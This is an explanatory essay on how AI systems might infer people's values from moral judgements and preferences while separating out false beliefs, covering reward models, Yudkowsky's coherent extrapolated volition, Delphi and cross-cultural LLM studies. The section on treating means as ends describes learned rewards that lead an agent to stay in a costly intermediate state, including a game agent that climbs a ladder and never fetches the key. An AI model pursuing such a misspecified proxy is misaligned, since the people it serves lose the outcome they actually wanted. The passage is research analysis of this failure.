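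$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

$$\text{cumulative advantage} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q_*(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t) \right]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The term *r*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) is the reward for taking action *a*<sub>t</sub> in situation *s*<sub>t</sub>. Partial return adds up only the rewards within the stretch. *V*<sub>*</sub>(*s*) is the total future reward a person could get by acting as well as possible from situation *s*, and *Q*<sub>*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total if the person first takes action *a*. Their difference measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. Bootstrapped return is partial return plus *V*(*s*<sub>T</sub>), the reward the person expects, correctly or not, after the stretch ends.

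Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the models with a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows it taking one step to the left edge, and clip B shows it taking two steps elsewhere. On the partial return model, everyone should prefer A, since −1 is better than −2. But people who think the left edge is a dead end may well prefer B, while those who think the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer A.

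Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups expect 5 units of future reward from where B ends. People who believe in the shortcut expect 9 from the left edge, so they score A at −1 + 9 = 8 and B at −2 + 5 = 3. People who think it is a dead end expect only 1, so they score A at −1 + 1 = 0 and B at 3. The two groups rank A and B differently even though they want the same treasure and dislike the same costs.

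Suppose there is no shortcut, and the program's model correctly omits one. If the program uses cumulative advantage and assumes that people know there is no shortcut, it will explain their preference for A by inferring a large reward at the left edge. It will have mistaken their false belief in a shortcut for a goal, as it might with society C. If it uses bootstrapped return, it can attribute the preference to *V*, which represents what people expect to happen next, and leave the reward *r* unchanged.

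A program can separate *r* from *V* because *V* depends only on the situation in which a clip ends. If two clips end in the same situation, *V* is the same for both and cancels out, so any preference between them must come from *r*. Once the program knows *r*, it can work out *V* by comparing clips with different endings.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function can represent what people want over an unlimited future. The second is that people judge every clip by imagining the future in one consistent way, in which the clip has only a temporary effect on what happens later. The following table shows when a program recovers people's goals if their beliefs about how the world works are false:

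| How people actually choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the best assumption for a program to make, but it does not always work. If people judge each action by how far it falls short of what they wrongly consider best, none of the three models will recover their goals. If people's beliefs were correct, all three would succeed in the middle row.

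Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. Only one believed the robot could pass through the walls. From about 15,000 choices between two clips by each person, the method recovered their shared reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place. The researchers generated the choices from their own model of how people choose, so the test shows only that the method works if that model is accurate.

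The method also needs people to see outcomes. A clip shows what happened after each action, but the verdict "lending at interest is wrong" includes no outcome. To apply the idea to society C, an interviewer could tell two complete stories in which a merchant borrows and trades, ending up equally rich in both but paying interest in only one. People who forbid interest only because they fear it will ruin borrowers have no reason to prefer either story, but people who object to interest itself should prefer the one without it.

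People who compare an AI system's behaviour may also have false beliefs about the system. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot is too clumsy for a narrow path may prefer that it take a long detour, and so teach it to avoid the path. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming participants changed both what they believed a system could do and which behaviour they preferred. Simulations also showed that preferences based on mistaken beliefs about a system could make it perform worse. The researchers have yet to confirm the effect by training a complete system on human judgements. But their study has the same advantage as Wainryb's experiments, since it changes a belief and then looks for a change in preferences.

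### Treating means as ends

A terminal value is something people value for itself, and an instrumental value is something they value because they believe it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

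Getting this wrong may seem a minor error, since an assistant that pursues Alice's means should at least bring her closer to her ends. Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which the result is as bad as possible. A machine moves between three situations. The common one is worth 0. From there, an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability *ε*, and leads to an intermediate situation that costs 1. From the intermediate situation the machine can stay where it is or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount *M*. After reaching the goal it returns to the common situation. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns on average

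$$\frac{\varepsilon (M-1)}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

per step. With *M* = 20 and *ε* = 1/15, this is about 1.12. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate situation for ever, at an average of −1.

Suppose the program wrongly gives the intermediate situation a reward of 2 because people welcome arrival there. By this measure, staying there earns 2 per step, while moving on earns about 1.29, because the machine would spend most of its time stuck in the common situation. The machine therefore stays, and people lose 1 unit at every step.

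Even a small mistake can keep the machine in the intermediate situation. Marklund and colleagues describe a learned reward as a mixture of the true reward and the value people attach to a situation because of what they expect to follow. Their formulas imply that the machine stays once this expected future value makes up about 13% of the mixture. If the goal is worth 1,000 and *ε* is 1/1,000, about 0.2% is enough.

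The standard method of learning from comparisons can cause this confusion, because it assumes that people judge only what a clip shows. Suppose two one-step clips start from the same place. People choose between them by what they expect to happen after each clip ends, but the program attributes their choice to the endings themselves. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the program will learn people's expectations and treat them as the reward. Earlier researchers had seen something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a program trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and stayed at the top without fetching the key.

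Marklund and colleagues prove that the outcome is very bad only for the three-situation example. They expect similar trouble wherever a goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step towards it is easy to repeat but undesirable in itself, but have not proved this. They also acknowledge that their definition of the confusion is probably too narrow for most real cases.

A moral rule can be a means to an end, like Alice's vegetables. Suppose society C forbids interest only to protect borrowers from ruin. A machine that treated the absence of interest as an end might keep blocking loans at interest even after every borrower had become a prosperous merchant. It might also neglect other ways of protecting poor borrowers, such as gifts or insurance, because they would not reduce the number of loans at interest.

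de Font-Reaulx thinks that learning why people value something would also help machines predict what else they value. He imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she does not want flu. A program that knows her reason can predict that she would welcome other ways of avoiding flu, even if she has never considered them. A program that knows only that she likes being vaccinated cannot. But such predictions depend on getting her beliefs right, and they work only for values that people really do hold for the sake of something else.

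### What two answers are worth

An interviewer could help a program decide why society C forbids interest. Suppose the program initially considers two hypotheses equally likely. One is that people in C have a false belief about who the borrowers are. The other is that they know who the borrowers are but are averse to interest as such. Both hypotheses predict the ban, so the ban leaves the probability of false belief at 0.5.

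The interviewer then asks a resident who borrows money in C, and she answers that most borrowers are in distress. Suppose the chance of this answer is 0.9 if the ban rests on a false belief and 0.3 if it rests on aversion. The probability of false belief rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

Next the interviewer asks whether lending at interest would be acceptable if the borrowers were merchants, and she says yes. Suppose the chance of this answer is 0.8 under false belief and 0.1 under aversion. The probability of false belief then rises to (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.96.

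Averse people might have a small chance of giving the second answer, because their aversion could be mild. In the first section's example, the true value of lending in C is 2.6, or 4 if every borrower is a merchant. People whose objection is 3 units would forbid lending in general but allow it to merchants, while people whose objection is 5 units would forbid both.

Liu and Ditto's experiments suggest that the figure of 0.3 may be too low, because people who disapprove of something tend to believe that it does harm. If averse people have a 0.8 chance of reporting that most borrowers are in distress, the first answer is worth very little:

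| Evidence so far | Probability of false belief if averse people seldom report distress (0.3) | Probability of false belief if they often do (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| The ban | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She says most borrowers are in distress | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| She also says lending to merchants would be fine | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The question about merchants is more useful because an averse person can easily say that borrowers suffer, but to give the second answer she must give up the ban in an imagined case. If averse people were just as ready to do that, the second answer would also be weak evidence.

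Multiplying the chances assumes that the two answers are independent once we know why C forbids interest, so that averse people who report distress are no more likely than other averse people to accept loans to merchants. That may be false, because someone who has just said that borrowers suffer may want to appear consistent. Suppose averse people still give each answer as often as in the first column of figures, but all those who accept loans to merchants have also reported distress. Then 10% of averse people give both answers instead of 3%, and the probability of false belief falls from 0.96 to 0.88. For the same reason, interviewing many residents adds less evidence than it seems to if they all learned their answers from the same teacher.

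A researcher would also have to estimate the chances of each answer. She could do this by studying people who later learned the facts, and comparing the earlier answers of those who changed their verdict with the answers of those who did not. But she would still have to assume that people in C resemble the people she studied.

### When nobody derived the rule from its effects

Both hypotheses may be wrong. As Sidgwick recognised, people often learn a rule without working out what it is good for. Children in C may have learned that interest is wrong, along with a standard explanation about desperate borrowers and a standard exception for merchants. As adults they could repeat all of it without ever having used the explanation to reach the rule.

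Suppose the program gives this third hypothesis the same starting probability as each of the other two, and people who learned the rule in this way give each answer as often as people with a real false belief. If averse people often report distress, the two answers now give false belief a probability of only 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.72 + 0.08), or about 0.47. Inherited custom has the same probability, and repeating the two questions will not separate them. A program that left custom out would report 0.90, and nothing in the answers would reveal the omission.

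Every method described here assumes that people's expectations produced their choices, and this assumption can be wrong as well as the probabilities. If the people of C never weighed borrowers' losses against their gains, a program can still find a weight and a believed share of distress loans that fit the ban, but these figures will not describe anyone's reasons. Predictions based on them may also fail. For example, the figures may imply that people in C care deeply about poor borrowers and will therefore support debt relief, when they have only learned a rule about interest.

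It is also unsafe to assume that people value an inherited rule for its own sake. Some may have come to find interest repugnant, but others may keep the rule because their neighbours do or, like the women of Yasawa, because they trust whoever taught it to them. If people in C kept the ban after accepting that most of their borrowers are merchants, a false belief would probably not be sustaining it, but they might still be following custom rather than acting on their own aversion to interest.

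## What a system should do with the differences it finds

Suppose a company trains a system on moral judgements from several countries and finds that the countries disagree. The company could have the system reproduce each country's judgements. It could instead have the system infer the values behind those judgements, correct false beliefs using better evidence, and work out what people with those values would then say. Or it could make the same corrections and treat any remaining disagreement as a real difference in values. The system must then either combine those values into one answer or keep them separate.

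A system that copies verdicts will keep the mistaken ban on lending at interest in the invented society C, while a system that corrects beliefs will lift it. The system that corrects beliefs will keep A's ban, but only if it uses A's own figures rather than a worldwide average. Correcting beliefs will not settle the disagreement over D's loans, because that disagreement comes from how little weight D's people give to distressed borrowers.

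| Policy | If most disagreement is derived | If much of it is fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce each code's verdicts | The system preserves mistakes that people would want to correct | The system follows each code's values, along with its mistakes |
| Keep the values and correct the beliefs | Most conflicts disappear, though rules still vary with circumstances | Many conflicts remain, and the policy has no way to settle them |
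| Correct the beliefs, then combine or separate what remains | Little remains, so the method hardly matters | The method decides many of the answers |

Copying gives no answer to cases that nobody has judged, even though it looks like the most modest policy. To predict how people would judge those cases, a system needs to know their reasons, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of the flu vaccination. Suppose a bank in C offers a loan on which the borrower pays interest only if his business succeeds. The existing ban does not show whether people in C want to protect borrowers from ruin or object to interest as such. They might welcome the loan in the first case, but would not in the second.

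### Ideal observers and informed attitudes

Philosophers worked out versions of the second policy long before anyone wanted to build it. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means, roughly, that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and vividly imagines how everyone involved is affected. He is consistent and has no personal stake or particular attachments, but is otherwise a normal human being.

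Firth's theory depends on convergence among ideal observers, because "any" in his definition means "every". If one ideal observer would disapprove of lending in D and another would approve, it is false that all would disapprove and false that all would approve. The loans would be neither wrong nor right by this definition, and a system built on Firth's theory would have no verdict to give.

Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi, proposed a version that does not need convergence. Harman (1978) explains in *What is Moral Relativism?* that Brandt suggested that someone who calls an act wrong means he would feel obliged not to do it if he were "normal, impartial, and fully informed". Brandt offered this as the meaning of a Hopi word close to "wrong", but later gave it up. The definition concerns only the speaker's own reaction, so two people can give opposite verdicts and both be correct.

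Harman considers two people who argue about abortion. One would feel obliged not to have an abortion even if she were fully informed and impartial, and the other would not. On Brandt's definition, each has made a true statement about herself, so they do not disagree. Harman finds this implausible because they think they do. A system built on this definition could answer each of them separately but could not give them a shared answer.

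Brandt returned to the subject in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This is a more realistic test than telling people the facts once. Someone who has avoided a food all his life may accept that it is safe and still need many meals to lose his disgust.

Firth's definition and Brandt's early one both require impartiality as well as information. Information alone would not change D's lending rule, but impartiality might, depending on what the word means. Westermarck thought a man could favour his own countrymen impartially if he allowed foreigners to favour theirs. If impartiality instead requires giving everyone full weight, D's people would have to forbid the loans, but applying the definition would then change their values as well as their beliefs.

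Harman did not expect informed people to converge. He suspected that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and are neither ignorant nor irrational. He argued that a moral demand applies to someone only if he accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect, so the demand not to kill does not apply to these criminals. Many people will take this as a reason to reject his view, but his example is still a problem for the second policy. A system that learned such a killer's values and corrected all his factual mistakes would still accept killing for gain, and it would be better informed about how to do it.

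### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar as the goal of a machine far more capable than its makers. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

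Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also accounts for how people would change by growing up together. The machine would predict what each person would want and act where the predictions agree. Yudkowsky calls the uncertainty of a prediction "spread", and he calls conflicts within one person's wishes "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the truth about the boxes at once, so the distance is short, but it would be long if he could not even understand what his future self wanted.

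Yudkowsky therefore assumes some convergence, but less than Firth needs. Under his procedure, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. He wanted the machine to need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which people could use to choose a different one.

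People's wants may converge less than he hoped, because knowledge can give people new ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a pattern in a mathematical game will die out. Nobody could have discovered the scientist's wish by correcting the hunter's beliefs about hunting. What the hunter would want after learning more may depend on what he learned first, and from whom.

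Yudkowsky's procedure also changes more than beliefs. In another of his examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, and refuting the stated reason would not remove it. But Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The machine would follow that hope and leave Steve alone. Firth writes impartiality into the definition of an ideal observer, whereas Yudkowsky relies on people's own wishes to be better. Lenders in D might therefore come to forbid their loans if they wished they cared more about the poor, but would not if they were content with themselves.

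### Who decides the facts

Any system that corrects beliefs needs a source of facts, and whoever chooses that source has power over the system's conclusions. To explore this problem, Yudkowsky imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers who want to build a powerful machine without ruining the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same machine. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, so they would do better to tell him to work out what he would want if he knew more, and to include all of humanity. Yudkowsky thinks each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

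This is a good argument for a procedure that does not mention anyone's conclusions. But each side may accept the procedure only because it expects to be proved right. Yudkowsky says he would not want the terrorists to discover beforehand that everyone ends up an atheist, since they might then interfere.

In less extreme cases, designers can often avoid deciding which factual claims are right. People who give distressed borrowers full weight allow lending if distress loans make up less than about 29% of all loans. If serious estimates range from 5% to 20%, a system can report that these people would allow lending, whichever estimate is right. If the estimates range from 20% to 40%, it can explain that the verdict depends on the true share and give both answers.

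A system can also show people the evidence and let them judge again. De Font-Reaulx asks, without answering, whether an AI should help a man smoke if he smokes only because he believes it is nearly harmless. Telling the man about the risk would respect both his values and his right to dispute the evidence. For similar reasons, Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should normally stop once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. But this works only when the system can consult the people it affects, and it cannot consult them if it silently applies corrected beliefs to millions of decisions.

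### Beliefs that people will not separate from their values

Religious beliefs are harder to correct. A Muslim who avoids interest because he believes that God forbids it has a derived disagreement with an atheist banker, but no evidence will satisfy them both. The designers impose their own view of religion if they replace the belief with theirs, but if they leave it alone, the system has not corrected every belief on which people disagree.

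The believer may also value his faith for itself, and would not regard losing it as a correction. Yudkowsky would call a wish muddled if someone refused to consider that he might be wrong and yet would be indignant if he turned out to be. That description fits a man who insists on the empty box better than it fits a believer, who may never meet anything he would recognise as showing that he was wrong.

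A reasonable compromise is to correct only those beliefs that fail by standards the believer already accepts. Salazar persuaded the Spanish Inquisition to distrust confessions of witchcraft without asking it to stop believing in the devil. Similarly, a system could tell a family in Bhubaneswar whether fish affects a widow's desires and say nothing about her husband's spirit. The disagreements that remain may be derived, but the system has to treat them like fundamental ones because it has no acceptable way to end them. So even if Boyd was right that factual agreement would end almost all moral disagreement, the third policy could still apply to many disagreements.

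### Rules whose benefits nobody knows

A rule may also do good for reasons nobody can state. The women of Yasawa, who avoided poisonous fish without knowing about the poison, might have told an interviewer that eel would give the baby smelly joints. A system that refuted this belief and dropped the rule would have made them less safe.

A careful system would treat the rule as evidence that eel may be harmful. Suppose a meal of eel is worth 1 unit, and there is a 10% chance that the rule prevents an unknown harm of 20 units. The expected value of eating eel is 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so the system should keep the rule while someone tests the fish. If the tests reduce the chance to 2%, the value becomes 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.6 and the system can drop the rule.

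Used without limits, this argument would justify keeping every old rule, including C's ban on lending. Designers have to ask how people could have come to follow a beneficial rule without understanding it. On Yasawa, people could have copied the healthier families. Under C's ban, people couldn't see what loans would have done for borrowers, so the ban's age is weaker evidence that it does any good.

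### Whose welfare counts

Better information does not determine how much weight to give a stranger, a slave or an animal. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of people would remain selfish even after the machine had extrapolated their wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. He hoped this would not happen but said his proposal did not rule it out.

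He refused to build a list of rights into the machine, because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone and he expected to get some of the rights wrong. The most he would accept was a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off. But the judge would need values too, and the programmers would have to choose the judge, so his proposal limits what they can impose without removing their influence.

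Firth's requirement of impartiality would protect the 20% more reliably. Designers who adopt it should say openly that they have made a moral choice. It may be a good choice, but they have not reached it by giving people better information, and some of those people would reject it.

### Combining or separating what remains

Designers who want one answer for everyone need a way to combine values. Suppose a lender operates under D's conditions, where 80% of loans go to people in distress. The loans are worth −7.2 by B's values and +0.4 by D's. If the two peoples are equal in number, the average is −3.4, so a system that goes by the average forbids the loans. If D's people make up 70% of the total, a majority vote allows the loans, but the average is 0.3 × (−7.2) + 0.7 × 0.4 = −1.88, so the averaging system still forbids them. D's people would have to make up about 95% of the total before the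 average became positive, because the loans are worth only slightly more than zero by D's values and far less than zero by B's.

Averaging also makes a harmless failure of identifiability harmful. D's verdicts alone don't determine whether D's figure is 0.4 or 8, since multiplying all of D's values by 20 leaves every verdict in D the same. But if B and D are equally numerous, using 8 instead of 0.4 raises the average from −3.4 to +0.4, and the system would allow the loans. The designers therefore have to choose a common scale. They might assume that both peoples care equally about a merchant's profit, which is another moral judgement.

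A system could instead keep the codes separate and apply each where people accept it. This works well for greetings but badly where the people who bear the losses had little say in the code, as may be true of D's distressed borrowers and of the Druze wives who called their husbands' demands unfair. A system can also report what different codes require without endorsing any of them. Harman's example is "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek", which a speaker can say while preparing to hit back. Such a report helps someone who wants to understand a custom, but it doesn't help a system that has to approve or refuse a loan.

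Yudkowsky's preference for preventing things over causing them does not settle such cases either, because refusing all loans prevents harm to people in distress but also takes away a merchant's profit.

### Delphi

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) followed the first policy for a single population. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by online workers, mostly educated white Americans. Delphi approved of killing a bear to save a child but not of killing one to please a child. It matched the workers' judgements in 92.8% of cases it had not seen, while GPT-4, which was given no examples from the collection, matched them in 79.5%.

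Judgements like these require factual knowledge. Nobody can judge whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, without knowing what might happen. Jiang and colleagues therefore built Delphi from a model that earlier researchers had trained on common-sense questions. But Delphi does not separate its facts from its verdicts. When the researchers entered "throwing a metal ball", its output was that this was dangerous, which is a prediction of harm.

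The same difficulty affects one of Jiang and colleagues' tests for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When they changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a claim about which rights people actually have, and in some countries that claim would be false. So some of the disagreements they counted as bias may have been descriptions of other people's prejudice.

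Delphi correctly labelled kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. To reduce its errors, Jiang and colleagues trained one version on more judgements and gave another a set of ten moral principles. The second version also used a program that infers likely features of an act, such as harm. Those inferences are a step towards separating facts from verdicts, but they do not show what the workers who made the original judgements believed.

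### Language models in several languages

General language models have similar trouble reproducing the moral judgments of people in different countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with the World Values Survey and surveys by the Pew Research Center. Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, often matched public opinion better. But some models' answers ran in the opposite direction to the surveys, and a model that matched Western opinion could be far from opinion in communities poorly represented in its training data. According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), the models it tested made most topics seem more widely agreed on, and more acceptable, than the surveys did. Models trained in many languages were not clearly better. A system that overstates agreement hides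 disagreements before anyone can ask what causes them.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 freely available models, including some from 2026, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas came with judgements by speakers of each language. The researchers scored the models on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Language | Match with judgements by its own speakers |
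|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models' verdicts changed with the language, but not reliably towards its speakers' views. On a Chinese set of dilemmas with Chinese judgements, the models did best in Russian. Some of the gap in the table may have other causes. For example, Hindi speakers may agree less among themselves, which would make their majority view harder to predict even with a perfect model. None of the models has more than 70 billion parameters, so larger commercial systems may do better.

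Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons one model gave for its verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. Appeals to God's commands were rare in every language, even Arabic. So the model's verdicts varied more than its stated reasons. But a model's explanation may have little to do with its verdict, so this does not show that the same values produced different verdicts through different beliefs.

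The dilemmas with speakers' own judgements come from UniMoral, which Shivani Kumar and David Jurgens describe in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025). Of the collections described here, it comes closest to recording beliefs alongside verdicts. Its annotations cover the chosen action, the factors that contributed to the choice, and the action's consequences. But a consequence that someone names after choosing may justify the choice without having motivated it. The annotations also don't show how likely the person thought that consequence was, or what they expected from the other choice.

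Researchers have also recorded people's countries along with their preferences, as the Moral Machine did for choices about crashes. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. Such data could show that Nigerians and Finns prefer different answers about disciplining children, but the preferences alone would not show whether they expect different effects on the child.

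### What to ask annotators

A better dataset would record what annotators believe and how they would judge a case if the facts were different. For example, a story about a son who moves his elderly father into a care home should specify the circumstances that might otherwise vary between countries, such as whether the family can afford the home, who else could look after the father, and what he wants.

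Researchers could then ask these questions:

1. Is the son's decision wrong, and if so, how serious is it compared with, say, missing his father's birthday?
2. Out of 100 such fathers, how many would be unhappy in the home after a year, and how many if they stayed with the family?
3. Whose evidence about this would you trust?
4. Who else would gain or lose, and how much?
5. Would the decision still be wrong if none of these people were worse off?
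6. If so, would it still be wrong if the people who taught you the rule said that it no longer applied?

Half the annotators should answer the second question before the first, since people may adjust their beliefs to a verdict they have just given. The third question gives the system a source of facts that the annotators accept. The last two are meant to show whether people object to the act itself and whether they follow a rule because they trust whoever taught it to them.

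The researchers should then vary the facts, as Wainryb did. They could tell different groups in each country that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 of every 100 fathers in such homes are unhappy, without changing the number for fathers who stay with the family. A country's switching point is the number of unhappy fathers at which half of its annotators condemn the son. The researchers must also check that annotators accepted the number they were told, by asking how many fathers in the story they really think would be unhappy.

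Suppose people in country X condemn the son and people in country Y do not. Here are three possible explanations:

| What differs | X believes; X switches at | Y believes; Y switches at | If both learn that the true number is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 70; 50 | 20; 50 | Neither condemns him |
| Values | 40; 25 | 40; 60 | X still condemns him and Y does not |
| Both | 70; 30 | 20; 50 | X still condemns him and Y does not |

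Different switching points are evidence that the groups' values differ, if both groups accepted the same facts. In the first row, the system should correct the beliefs. In the second, it has to combine the two views or keep them apart. In the third, what it should do depends on the true number. If that number were 60, both countries would condemn the son despite their different values, and the system would have nothing to combine.

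Asking about only one number could be misleading. In the second row, if the researchers told everyone that 90 fathers in 100 are unhappy, people in both countries would condemn the son and the difference in values would not appear. Differences in switching points can also come from other beliefs. People in X, for example, might expect grandchildren to learn from the son's example and neglect their own parents. The researchers should therefore hold constant any belief that annotators mention in answer to the fourth question and run the comparison again. If the switching points converge, that belief explained the difference.

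Another test would change who bears the loss. If people in X condemn the son for moving his father but accept the same risk of unhappiness for an elderly servant, they either give the servant's happiness less weight or think the son owes the servant less. The researchers should also include elderly people among the annotators, because adult children might agree on a rule that their parents would reject. Finally, they should show some annotators real evidence about care homes and question them again some months later, to see whether their verdicts change as predicted from their earlier answers.

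Asking 100 people for each of the five numbers in each of two countries takes 1,000 judgements per story, so a dataset the size of Delphi's, 1.7 million judgements, would cover only about 1,700 stories. Researchers could ask the full set of questions only about the acts on which countries disagree most, starting with those where a wrong answer would hurt people who have no say in the rule.
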